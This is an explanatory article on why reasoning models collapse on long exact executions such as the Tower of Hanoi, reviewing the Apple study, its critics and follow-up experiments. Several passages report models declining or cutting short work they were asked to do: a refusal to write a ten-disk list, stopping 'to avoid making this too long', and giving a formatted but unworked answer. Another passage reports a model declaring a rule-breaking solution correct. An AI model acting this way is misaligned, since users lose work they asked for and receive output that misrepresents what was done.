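# Why reasoning models collapse on long exact executions such as the Tower of Hanoi

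## What is a long exact execution, and why use the Tower of Hanoi to test it?

A long exact execution means carrying out a known procedure over many steps, where each step depends on the one before and a single mistake spoils the result. Adding up two thousand numbers by hand is an example. Each step is easy for anyone who has learned addition, but few people would expect to finish without a mistake. An ordinary computer program can do such work without error. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are less reliable at it, and researchers disagree about what that weakness means. The disagreement became heated in June 2025, when *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple, reported that models which solve small Tower of Hanoi puzzles fail almost completely on somewhat larger ones.

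### How a language model writes a long answer

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word; for Claude, Anthropic's *Glossary* puts the average at about 3.5 English characters. The model takes the user's prompt and everything it has written so far as input, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. Writing a list of a thousand moves therefore takes many thousands of predictions. Each prediction depends on the tokens before it, including any mistakes, and because the model cannot delete a token, it can only correct a mistake later in the text.

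A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At zero it always takes the most likely token, and higher values make it more likely to take others. This randomness does little harm in an essay, but at move 600 of a puzzle with one right continuation, an unlucky pick is an error. Setting the temperature to zero prevents unlucky picks, but the software will still take a wrong token if the model gives it the highest probability. Anthropic also warns that even at zero, the same prompt can produce different outputs on different calls.

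A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before its final answer. In a puzzle, the model might try a move, check it against the rules, and start again from an earlier position. The tokens in this working are called thinking tokens, or reasoning tokens in OpenAI's terminology. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands per response.

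Every model has an output limit, the largest number of tokens it may produce in one response, and thinking tokens count towards it along with the answer. A model can therefore reach the limit before it writes any visible answer, as OpenAI warns its customers. The Apple group allowed most of the models it tested 64,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* now lists 128,000 for Claude Fable 5.2 and the company's other current models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the same figure for that model. The context window, the total text a model can take into account, is far larger, at about a million tokens for these models. When the prompt is short and the answer is long, the model reaches the output limit first.

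### The rules and the number of moves

The French mathematician Édouard Lucas brought out the Tower of Hanoi in 1883. It has three pegs and a number of disks, all of different sizes, which start in a stack on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to get the whole stack onto another peg under three rules:

1. Only one disk may move at a time.
2. Only the top disk on a peg may move.
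3. A larger disk may never lie on a smaller one.

The fewest moves that will do it, for $N$ disks, is $2^N - 1$. The proof is short, and *Generalizations of the Hanoi Towers Problem* sets it out as follows. Write $T(N)$ for the smallest possible number of moves. At some point the largest disk has to move. At that moment it must be alone on its peg, and the peg it goes to must be empty, so the other $N-1$ disks must all be sitting on the third peg. Getting them there is a Tower of Hanoi puzzle in its own right, with one disk fewer, and takes at least $T(N-1)$ moves. The largest disk then needs at least one move. Bringing the smaller disks back on top of it takes at least $T(N-1)$ moves again. No solution can be shorter than the sum of these, and a player who does exactly this, and no more, reaches the sum:

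$$T(N) = 2\,T(N-1) + 1, \qquad T(1) = 1.$$

Adding 1 to both sides gives $T(N) + 1 = 2\,(T(N-1) + 1)$. So $T(N) + 1$ starts at 2 and doubles with each added disk, which makes it $2^N$.

| Disks | Fewest moves |
|---:|---:|
| 5 | 31 |
| 8 | 255 |
| 10 | 1,023 |
| 12 | 4,095 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 |

Lucas's game came with a legend that priests are moving a tower of 64 golden disks and that the world will end when they finish. At one move per second, they would need about 585 billion years.

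Three disks take seven moves. In the table below, the pegs are A, B and C, disk 1 is the smallest, and the tower must move from A to C. The last three columns list the disks on each peg after the move, from bottom to top.

| Move | In binary | Disk | From, to | A | B | C |
|---:|---:|---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| start | | | | 3 2 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 001 | 1 | A to C | 3 2 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 010 | 2 | A to B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
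| 3 | 011 | 1 | C to B | 3 | 2 1 | – |
| 4 | 100 | 3 | A to C | – | 2 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 101 | 1 | B to A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 110 | 2 | B to C | 1 | – | 3 2 |
| 7 | 111 | 1 | A to C | – | – | 3 2 1 |

These seven moves follow the structure of the proof. Moves 1 to 3 carry the two smaller disks to B, move 4 shifts the largest, and moves 5 to 7 put the two smaller ones back on top of it.

### Choosing the next move

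The procedure in the proof is recursive, meaning it solves a puzzle by calling itself to solve smaller ones. It takes only a few lines to write down but is awkward to run by hand. With ten disks, a player can be up to ten sub-tasks deep and has to remember which ones are half finished.

An easier method uses the order in which the disks move. In the table that order is 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1. With four disks it is the same seven numbers, then a 4, then the same seven again. Herter and Rote (2016), in *Loopless Gray Code Enumeration and the Tower of Bucharest*, relate this sequence to counting in binary. When the move number is written in binary, the place of its rightmost 1, counted from the right, is the number of the disk to move. For example, move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its rightmost 1 is in the third place, so disk 3 moves.

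The recursion explains why this works. The largest disk moves once, in the middle, at move $2^{N-1}$, which in binary is a 1 followed by $N-1$ zeros. The smaller disks move in the same order before and after that move. Adding $2^{N-1}$ to an earlier move's number puts a 1 at the front and leaves the rightmost 1 in place, so the rule picks the same disk in both halves.

There remains the question of where the disk should go. Disk 1 moves on every odd-numbered turn, and it always travels round the pegs in the same direction. In the three-disk solution it goes from A to C, to B, to A and to C again. If the number of disks is odd, its first move is to the target peg; if the number is even, its first move is to the spare peg. On the even-numbered turns the player has no choice at all. Nothing may lie on disk 1, so the move must be between the two other pegs, and of the two disks on top there only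 the smaller can go onto the larger (or onto the bare peg, if one is empty). The whole solution, for any number of disks, comes down to this:

1. Move disk 1 one peg further in its fixed direction.
2. Make the only legal move that does not involve disk 1. If there is none, the puzzle is finished.
3. Go back to 1.

A solver can even work out a move without looking at the pegs or tracing the other disks' moves. Herter and Rote state that every disk keeps to a fixed direction, with the odd-numbered disks going one way round and the even-numbered disks the other. In a ten-disk puzzle, again with the tower going from A to C, move 12 belongs to disk 3, which moves at turns 4, 12, 20 and so on. With ten disks, the odd-numbered ones travel from A to B to C, so disk 3 goes from A to B at turn 4 and from B to C at turn 12.

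So each move is easy to choose. Even a player who knew none of these rules would never have more than three legal moves, two for disk 1 and one for some other disk. Ten disks are hard because the player has to make 1,023 easy moves in a row and, if choosing each move from the disks' current positions, keep a correct record of those positions.

### Planning and execution

Planning is deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution is carrying them out. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction, using the example of booking a flight. The plan might be to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, and then choose by cost and travel time. Execution is looking up each of these items and combining it with the results of earlier look-ups. In the Tower of Hanoi, the plan is the short rule above,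 and the execution is the list of moves.

You can't tell from a wrong list of moves alone whether a model never had a workable rule or had one and lost its place at, say, move 400. Sinha and colleagues think the models in the Apple study had the rule and lost their place, because they followed the correct plan for many steps before they failed. This is good evidence but not proof. The order in which the disks move begins the same way for every size of puzzle, so a model could reproduce a fair stretch of it from memory without having a rule for completing the puzzle.

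A cleaner test puts the plan in the prompt, so that the model only has to execute it. *LEAD* (2026) does this with the Tower of Hanoi, and also requires the model to write down the position of the disks after every move. A program can then check separately whether the model chose the move that the rule demands and whether it updated the position correctly. Suppose a model solving the three-disk puzzle makes move 3 correctly, taking disk 1 from C to B, but writes that disk 1 is still on C. Move 4 should take disk 3 to an empty peg C, but it is illegal according to that record, so a model that applies the rule faithfully to its own record will make a mistake.

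### Why researchers use puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles because they distrusted the usual tests, which are collections of mathematics and programming problems. Such problems often end up in models' training data, and a model may then do well by remembering the answers. Shojaee and colleagues suspected this had happened with the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Human contestants did better on the 2025 papers than on the 2024 ones, but the models did worse, as they might if the older questions had been in their training data. Collections of problems also provide no good way to make a question harder while keeping it the same kind of question.

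Adding a disk to the Tower of Hanoi does that. The rules fit in a few lines of the prompt, the shortest solution is known for every size, and a small program can check an answer of any length. The Apple group's program goes through the moves in order and checks that the peg numbers exist, that the starting peg has a disk, that the named disk is on top of that peg, and that no larger disk is placed on a smaller one. It then compares the final position with the goal. Whole-run accuracy is the share of attempts in which every move is legal and the final position matches the goal. For a failed attempt, the program also gives the position of the first error.

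The Apple group did not require the shortest solution, which makes the test a little more forgiving than the phrase "exact execution" suggests. *Fibonacci-like sequences for variants of the tower of Hanoi* (2022) notes that the shortest solution is unique and passes through $2^N$ positions. The disks can stand on the pegs in $3^N$ ways, so for ten disks the shortest solution uses 1,024 of 59,049 positions. An illegal move ends the attempt, but after a legal move off the shortest path, the model can still reach the goal if it detects the mistake and finds a way back.

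The puzzle has two drawbacks as a test. It is the standard textbook example of recursion, so a model has almost certainly seen the solution in training. The number of disks also gives only coarse control over length, because each new disk roughly doubles the number of moves, from 127 with seven disks to 255 with eight. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) avoids both problems with a variant that always has ten disks. The experimenters vary how many of the first moves the model must give. They also label the disks in a random order instead of by size, which makes a memorised list of moves useless. A model that knows the method can still use it, but must apply it while keeping track of which label belongs to which size.

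The Apple study used three other puzzles besides the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, $N$ red and $N$ blue checkers start on opposite sides of one empty square and have to change places. They can only move forwards, by sliding into the empty square or jumping over a single checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Some of the larger versions turned out to have no solution. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern by moving one top block at a time.

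Checker Jumping and River Crossing need far fewer moves than the Tower of Hanoi. Checker Jumping takes $(N+1)^2 - 1$ moves, which is 24 for four checkers of each colour, and River Crossing with three pairs takes 11. But River Crossing offers more options at each turn than the Tower of Hanoi, and no two-line rule picks out the right one, so a model that fails after four crossings may well have had no plan to execute.

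## What did the Apple study test, and what did it find?

Shojaee and colleagues revised their June 2025 study later that year and added an appendix responding to their critics. They also published a shorter version at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The revision leaves out Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, after critics objected to both. Every model in the study dates from early 2025 or slightly before, and their developers have since released much stronger ones.

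### The models and their instructions

The study mainly compares models that write out their working with near-identical models that do not. One pair is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched on and off. Another is DeepSeek's V3, which answers directly, and R1, a reasoning model built on the same network. Because the models in each pair are the same size, a difference in accuracy should come from the working and the training behind it.

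The group chose these two pairs because both companies let outsiders read their models' reasoning. OpenAI does not, so the group used its reasoning model o3-mini only in analyses that need just accuracy and token counts. The group ran o3-mini at medium and high settings, and also tested a smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The conference version adds another pair, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, in an appendix.

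The Tower of Hanoi prompt gives the rules and a solution for three disks, and requires a list of moves that specifies the disk, its starting peg and its destination peg for each move. It also requires the complete list whenever the model explores a possible solution in its working. This let the researchers' software extract candidate solutions from the working, but it also makes long puzzles use many tokens. The models could not run code.

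Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times at a temperature of 1.0. Claude and the DeepSeek models had a limit of 64,000 tokens. The researchers discarded responses that didn't follow the required format and checked the rest with a puzzle simulator.

Twenty-five attempts measure accuracy fairly coarsely, in steps of four percentage points. A model that solves one puzzle in ten on average would still fail all 25 about 7% of the time. The preprint describes performance "collapsing to zero" beyond a certain size, but the conference text's "near-zero" is safer.

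### Three ranges of difficulty

On the easiest puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On larger puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest puzzles, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds, though the reasoning models reached zero at somewhat larger sizes.

A reasoning model uses many more tokens on each attempt, so comparing single attempts favours it. To correct for this, Shojaee and colleagues also compared the models at equal token budgets. If one attempt with thinking uses as many tokens as ten without, the model without thinking gets ten tries and succeeds if any of them is right. Researchers call this measure pass@k, where k is the number of tries. In the conference text, Shojaee and colleagues report the same three ranges in this comparison, averaged over the four puzzles.

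The study's best evidence that thinking helps comes from the medium-sized puzzles. Models without thinking did worse on these even when they had the same number of tokens to spend, so repeated tries could not match the benefit of thinking. On MATH-500, a standard collection of mathematics problems, the same token budget was enough for them to catch up.

The third range is less surprising than it sounds, because any solver that makes occasional mistakes will nearly always fail once the puzzle is large enough. Disks can be added to the Tower of Hanoi without limit, and nobody expects a model, or a person with a pencil, to write out all the moves for 64 of them. The experiment is useful for measuring the size at which a model nearly always fails and how quickly its accuracy falls.

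### Where accuracy collapsed

With five disks, which take 31 moves, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was almost always right. According to the revised preprint, the reasoning models began to collapse at seven and eight disks, or 127 and 255 moves. DeepSeek-R1 still solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. (That figure fits four successes in 22 attempts but is not possible with 25, perhaps because some answers had the wrong format and were not counted.) R1 still collapsed when the test was repeated at temperature zero.

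A follow-up, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), summarises the failures as broken rules, repeated positions and invalid sequences, after the models had handled the opening moves well. A model that repeats a position has made only legal moves, but may have lost its place in the procedure. An illegal move instead suggests that the model's record of the disks no longer matches the real position, or that the model did not use a record.

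The models failed on the other puzzles at much lower move counts. Accuracy collapsed on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and on Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24. Yet the same models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that need about 100 moves. The number of moves therefore predicts failure within one type of puzzle but not across types.

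Shojaee and colleagues suggest that training data explains the difference, since the web has many worked solutions to the Tower of Hanoi and probably few to larger River Crossing puzzles. They add that River Crossing isn't harder in principle at these sizes, because there are far fewer possible sequences of 11 crossings than of 255 disk moves. But that comparison matters only to a solver that searches blindly, and a solver that knows the rule for the Tower of Hanoi doesn't need to search. River Crossing has no such rule, so the models may have failed at planning there and at execution in the Tower of Hanoi. The group is cautious about comparing different puzzles, and uses puzzle size mainly to track a model's behaviour within one puzzle.

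A similar pattern has appeared in newer models. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet on nine kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi. They report high accuracy on small puzzles and abrupt drops, often of more than 50%, beyond a certain size. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

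Their definition of collapse is weaker than the Apple group's, though. Utsho and colleagues place the threshold wherever accuracy falls most steeply as the puzzle grows:

$$\lambda^* = \arg\max_{\lambda} \left| \frac{d\,\mathrm{Acc}(\lambda)}{d\lambda} \right|$$

Here $\lambda$ is the size of the puzzle and $\mathrm{Acc}(\lambda)$ is the success rate at that size. Every curve that falls has a steepest point, so a model can have a threshold in this sense even if its accuracy stays well above zero. Two models can also share the pattern but have very different thresholds. The study is good evidence that accuracy still falls as puzzle size increases in models released after the Apple study, but not that these newer models fail at seven or eight disks.

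### Working that grew and then shrank

As disks were added, the average number of thinking tokens rose at first, then began to fall close to the size at which accuracy collapsed, and kept falling as the puzzles grew. It fell even though each added disk doubles the length of the solution and the prompt asks for a complete list of moves. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smallest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

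Shojaee and colleagues find this strange because the models were "mostly" well below their output limits, in the wording of the conference text. A model that fails with tens of thousands of tokens left could in principle have used them to check its moves or start again. The researchers conclude that reasoning models have a built-in limit on how much extra reasoning can help them as problems get harder.

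The token counts alone show only that the working got shorter, which can happen for reasons that have little to do with the puzzle's difficulty. For example, *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes someone who reran the Hanoi prompts and found that above about seven disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stated the algorithm and wrote out an answer without working through the individual moves.

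### Right and wrong solutions inside the working

Because the prompt asked for complete lists of moves, the group could check the solutions a model tried before answering, which they did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their software searched the model's reasoning for anything formatted as a list of moves, ran each list through the simulator, and recorded how far into the reasoning it appeared.

With one to four disks, the model usually found a correct solution early and then wrote wrong ones, a pattern researchers call overthinking. With five to seven disks, early attempts tended to be wrong and later ones were more often correct. With eight or more disks, almost no attempts were correct at any point. The model often settled on an early wrong solution and spent its remaining tokens without correcting it.

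The software counted solutions in a way that makes overthinking look worse than it was. If the same list of moves appeared several times, the software kept only the first copy. Suppose a model finds the right answer early and then checks it five times. The software counts one correct solution, near the start. If the model later tries a different list that is wrong, the software counts that list at its later position. Small puzzles have few sensible correct solutions, so the later entries were bound to include a large share of wrong ones.

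The preprint includes an example of such checking from a puzzle with only two disks. Claude found the three-move solution at once and then restated it six times. The repetition was wasteful, but there was a reason for it. Claude flagged a possible typo in the prompt's goal, because the description of the last peg appeared to leave out a disk, and it kept returning to what the goal was.

The results for larger puzzles do not depend on this quirk. Even when repeated copies of a correct solution are dropped, the first copy always counts, and with eight or more disks there was hardly ever a correct solution.

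A second printed example shows a different weakness: Claude could not reliably apply a rule it had been given. Working on River Crossing with two pairs, it repeatedly rejected legal positions because it thought they broke the safety rule. It then accepted a crossing that did break the rule, leaving an actor with the other actor's agent, and declared the whole solution correct. The attempt failed after only a few crossings. Going back over its work did not help, because Claude applied the rule just as unreliably when checking.

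### Putting the algorithm in the prompt

To test whether the models failed because they could not work out a method, Shojaee and colleagues gave them one for the Tower of Hanoi. They added pseudocode, an informal description of a program, to the usual prompt. It described the familiar recursive procedure, a function that calls itself once to move the smaller disks out of the way and again to bring them back. In a note below the pseudocode, they reminded the model to keep track of the top disk on each peg and told it that it could use the algorithm as a scratchpad. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at roughly the same number of disks. The researchers had expected that following a method would take much less computation than finding one. They took the result as evidence that the models have trouble carrying out and checking logical steps, as well as finding a strategy.

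Critics replied that the models had already learned this algorithm from their training data. If so, the pseudocode added no information, and there was no reason to expect accuracy to change. This is a fair objection to treating the experiment as a test of whether models can use instructions. But if the models had already learned the method and still failed at eight disks, the problem was in executing it.

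The experiment has two other weaknesses. The prompt offered the algorithm but did not require the model to follow it, so the model may have ignored it in some attempts. The algorithm was also the recursive version, which is awkward to run by hand. A model might do better with the simple rule of alternating between moving the smallest disk and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it.

*A model of errors in transformers* partly answers both points. Its prompt replaces the recursion with the binary rule for choosing each disk, and it shuffles the labels so that a model can't rely on a memorised list. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of required moves grew. The failure on the Tower of Hanoi therefore does not seem to come from lacking a method, or from the particular method that the Apple group supplied.

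To answer the objection about training data, the group repeated the experiment for the revised version on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle where supplying the algorithm should help more. Again, accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and models collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The group concluded that models have difficulty executing algorithms in general, not just for the Tower of Hanoi.

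The Checker Jumping pseudocode describes a backtracking search rather than a plan. It goes through the board square by square, trying a step and then a jump to the right for each red checker, and a step and then a jump to the left for each blue one. If a sequence of moves reaches a dead end, the solver has to back up and try another. A function called TryMove makes the moves, but the pseudocode doesn't define it, apart from a note that it should check them against the rules.

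This leaves a lot to the solver, even on a small board. With two checkers of each colour, the starting position is `RR_BB`. The first legal move in the scan slides the inner red checker right, giving `R_RBB`. The next slides the other red checker right, giving `_RRBB`. No legal move remains, because checkers can't move backwards or jump over two others, so the solver has to undo the last move and look for another.

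If it carries on like this, always scanning from the left, it makes 14 forward moves before it reaches the goal. Six of them lead into dead ends and have to be undone. The solution itself is the other eight:

| Move | Board afterwards |
|---:|:---:|
| start | `RR_BB` |
| 1 | `R_RBB` |
| 2 | `RBR_B` |
| 3 | `RBRB_` |
| 4 | `RB_BR` |
| 5 | `_BRBR` |
| 6 | `B_RBR` |
| 7 | `BBR_R` |
| 8 | `BB_RR` |

A model following the pseudocode has to find this list itself while keeping track of the branches it has tried. Larger boards have more dead ends. The pseudocode may even make the task longer for a model that had spotted a pattern in the moves.

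The Checker Jumping experiment was meant to separate finding a solution from executing it, but the pseudocode described a backtracking search, which is a way of finding a solution. A model that had no plan before reading the pseudocode still had none afterwards, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could have executed one. The result does show, more narrowly, that the general search procedure did not help.

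*LEAD* gives a real plan for this puzzle. Its prompt lists three patterns that make the puzzle impossible to finish, and the strategy is to make any legal move that avoids them. One pattern is an empty square with two red checkers directly to its right, unless those checkers have already reached their final places. A model that applies this strategy can reject a move that would produce `_RRBB`, and never has to backtrack. If the Apple group had supplied this strategy and accuracy had stayed the same, their conclusion about execution would be much stronger.

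### The position of the first error

The revised preprint gives these figures for the first error in failed attempts at the Tower of Hanoi:

| Disks | Moves in the shortest solution | First error |
|---:|---:|:---|
| 8 | 255 | typically around move 40 or 50 |
| 10 | 1,023 | typically around move 100 |
| 12 | 4,095 | sometimes before move 50 |

For eight disks, the document's reply to critics gives a figure of about 40, while its fuller analysis of failures gives about 50. By either figure, the models usually went wrong less than a quarter of the way through the shortest solution. In River Crossing with three pairs, the first error came as early as move 4 of 11.

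Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but sometimes failed before move 50 with 12. Shojaee and colleagues argue that a model applying one algorithm consistently should not fail earlier on the larger puzzle.

The puzzle's structure supports a stronger version of the study's point. To move 12 disks from peg A to peg C, a player must first move 11 disks to B, which requires first moving 10 disks to C. So the first 1,023 moves of the shortest 12-disk solution are exactly the 10-disk solution. The 10-disk solution likewise begins with the complete 8-disk solution. When Claude failed before move 50 with 12 disks, it failed on moves that it got right with 10.

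Adding two disks to the bottom of the stack can change how a model approaches those 50 moves, even though the correct moves stay the same. The model might work through them in less detail, or start by moving the smallest disk to the wrong peg. Chance could also explain some of the difference, because the position of the error varies between attempts. An occasional early error with 12 disks does not mean that the typical error came earlier.

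When results for all puzzle sizes were pooled, the models with thinking made their first error later on average than the models without thinking, but in most cases the position of that error varied more. On puzzles where both kinds of model had collapsed, such as the Tower of Hanoi with eight or more disks, the models without thinking sometimes got further before their first mistake.

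## Did the models fail because they ran out of room to write?

The objection to the Apple study that spread fastest was that the models had no room to write a complete answer. Each added disk roughly doubles the list of moves, so at some size the list exceeds the output limit and every attempt fails, however good the model is. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), a short comment that appeared within days of the study, argued that this explained the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. Alex Lawsen worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and "C. Opus" was Claude Opus, an Anthropic language model.

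### How many tokens a solution takes

The Apple prompt asks for each move as three numbers in square brackets. With the brackets and commas, that comes to about 10 tokens a move, according to a replication by the X user @scaling01 that thezvi quotes. A single list of moves for $N$ disks therefore takes about

$$T(N) \approx 10\,(2^N - 1)$$

tokens. Twelve disks need 4,095 moves, or 40,950 tokens, which fits within the Apple group's limit of 64,000. Thirteen disks need 81,910 tokens, which does not fit. Doubling the limit to the 128,000 tokens of today's Claude and GPT models makes room for only one more disk.

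The objection that the models ran out of room is correct for the largest puzzles. The first version of the Apple study went up to 20 disks, where the list of moves alone would take more than ten million tokens, so a score of zero there is not evidence about a model's reasoning. But the models were already failing at eight disks, where the list takes 2,550 tokens, about 4% of the limit.

The first version of Lawsen's comment arrived at a much lower limit. It put the cost at 5 tokens a move, but assumed that the models had to write out the full list again at every step. A list of $2^N - 1$ moves, written $2^N - 1$ times, takes about

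$$T(N) \approx 5\,(2^N - 1)^2$$

tokens. Opus and Lawsen reported that this left room for seven or eight disks in 64,000 tokens, just where accuracy had collapsed. Their own formula gives a different answer:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Tokens if rewritten at every step |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 63 | 630 | 19,845 |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 80,645 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 325,125 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 5,232,645 |
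| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 83,845,125 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 335,462,405 |

With rewriting, the limit falls at six disks for 64,000 tokens, and at seven for the 100,000 tokens that the comment gives for o3-mini.

The assumption that models rewrote the whole list after every move seems to come from the prompt's instruction to give a "complete list of moves" whenever a model explored a possible solution. That instruction requires only one list per candidate solution. The results also rule the assumption out, because DeepSeek-R1 solved some of the eight-disk puzzles within 64,000 tokens, and rewriting would have taken five times as many.

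The second version of the comment moved the rewriting calculation, with its limit of six to seven disks, to an appendix. The main text instead counted a single list at 10 tokens a move, which puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks. Opus and Lawsen concede there that accuracy collapses well before that limit. This is a large concession, because the match between the limit and the point of collapse had been the main evidence that the limit caused the collapse.

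RCR Wireless' *Anthropic fires back* first described the comment as Anthropic's own reply to Apple, and the trade publication later added a correction. The Decoder reported Lawsen's later explanation that he had meant the comment as a joke and that it was full of errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes part of this explanation, in which Lawsen says he intended "obvious satire" and realised his mistake when a researcher told him about regularly having to review conference submissions of about that quality. Researchers still went on to cite and test the comment's argument, and at least one of its points, the complaint about unsolvable River Crossing puzzles, was correct.

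### Room for the working

The working has to fit within the limit too. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom thezvi quotes, argued that many of the puzzles would need far more than 50,000 tokens of reasoning. This is a better objection than the one about the length of the answer, and a rough calculation shows where it applies. Set aside 10 tokens a move for the final list, and divide what remains of the 64,000 by the number of moves:

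| Disks | Tokens left for working, per move |
|---:|---:|
| 7 | 494 |
| 8 | 241 |
| 9 | 115 |
| 10 | 53 |
| 11 | 21 |
| 12 | 6 |

A careful solver might write down each move and then the position of every disk. With ten disks, that probably takes 35 to 45 tokens a move, which leaves room for one pass and almost no checking. With 11 disks, there isn't room for even one pass. So Greenblatt's objection holds from about 11 disks up, and ten disks is borderline. With eight disks, a model could work through the whole puzzle this way several times.

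Shojaee and colleagues replied that accuracy begins to collapse at roughly 100 to 200 moves, well within the models' output limits, and that the first error usually comes long before the end of the solution. To meet the objection, they dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, had made a similar argument in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. He called the objection partly true, since a 12-disk answer would be too long for some models, but pointed out that eight disks need only 255 moves.

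A later experiment supports them. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models on puzzles of up to eight disks, with a budget of 30,000 tokens, less than half of what the Apple group had allowed. No response reached the limit, yet accuracy still collapsed. They ran each puzzle only once per model, so the exact size at which a model failed could easily shift on a second run. But even one collapse with no truncated responses shows that truncation isn't necessary for a collapse.

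The positions of the first errors are also difficult to explain by a hard limit on response length. When a response hits the limit, the software cuts it off, so the list of moves ends early. A lack of room at move 255 cannot directly cause a wrong move at move 40. It could do so indirectly if the model skipped its working because the whole list looked too long to write.

### Stopping on purpose

Several people who reran the Apple prompts saw models stop early, well short of any limit. In one output from the @scaling01 replication, which Opus and Lawsen quote, the model wrote that the pattern continued but that "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". In the same replication, token use peaked at around 9 to 11 disks, the sizes at which the models began declining to write out every move.

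Lawrence Chan, of the evaluation group METR, reproduced the Tower of Hanoi results in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. From nine disks upwards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, give the correct algorithm, and then give a wrong list of moves in the required format, with no working in between. Claude Opus 4, which Chan tried in Anthropic's chatbot app, often refused to attempt the list and called the ten-disk puzzle "extremely tedious and error prone". Chan considers this good judgement and says he would write a script too.

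The software engineer Sean Goedecke tried some of the prompts on DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning is readable. With ten disks, R1 wrote early on that the solution takes 1,023 moves and that "generating all those moves manually is impossible". In *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Goedecke (2025) concludes that R1 then spends its effort looking for a shortcut and fails to find one. On this reading, somewhere past eight or nine disks the experiment stops testing whether a model can work through the sequence and starts testing whether it can invent a shortcut.

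The passage Goedecke prints is weaker evidence than this suggests. After calling the task impossible to do manually, R1 writes that it needs a systematic method for listing each move and starts to recall the iterative solution, which is a good way to produce the list. The printed text breaks off there, so it does not show R1 giving up. Goedecke also had reasoning output from only one model, and writes that he would concede the point if other models behaved differently.

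These reports describe three behaviours that would affect the Apple results differently. A flat refusal contains no list of moves, and Shojaee and colleagues discarded responses that did not follow the required format, so refusals may not appear in their accuracy figures. A list that stops with a remark about the pattern continuing would contain only legal moves but would not reach the goal. The early errors that the study reports differ from both, because they are wrong moves partway through a list.

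Chan saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt the full list of moves without any working, and this is the behaviour that matters most. A model that writes hundreds of moves without tracking the disks will probably make an early error, in an answer far shorter than the output limit, which is what the Apple group observed. The group's reply therefore refutes the claim that the models ran out of tokens, but it doesn't show that the models were trying to carry out the procedure step by step.

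Skipping could have caused the collapse only if it began early enough. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evidence conflicts at eight disks, the size that matters. The @scaling01 replication found skipping above about seven disks, while Chan noticed it from nine. The evidence for R1 is clearer. Goedecke reports that with fewer disks, R1 wrote that the task would be tedious but worked through the sequence anyway. In the Apple study, it solved fewer than one in five of the eight-disk puzzles. If Goedecke's description holds at that size, R1 mostly attempted the full sequence and got it wrong.

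Results on the other puzzles are evidence against skipping as a general explanation. Accuracy on River Crossing collapsed at 11 moves, too few for a model to skip the list because of its length. Goedecke accepts this as the best counter-argument from readers.

### Could training explain the shorter working?

Shojaee and colleagues took the fall in thinking tokens on large puzzles as a sign of a built-in limit on reasoning. The economist Kevin Bryan, whom thezvi also quotes, argues instead that developers train models to limit their working. If he had five minutes for a problem that needs an hour with pen and paper, he would offer an approximate answer or a rule of thumb, and he thinks the models are trained to do the same. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earned a high reward more likely. If the reward also favours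 brevity, the model learns to avoid long working that seems unlikely to help. Bryan adds that performance keeps improving when models use more tokens, but that only the companies can make them use more, because the public versions are trained not to "overthink".

This would explain the odd shape of the curve. While the puzzle is small enough to solve, more working earns a reward, so the working grows with the puzzle. Once success becomes unlikely, a long wrong answer earns no more than a short one and takes more computation. This explanation requires only a habit that different training could change, not a fixed ceiling on reasoning. Similarly, Goedecke would be surprised if nobody could prompt or fine-tune a model to persist with a simple algorithm.

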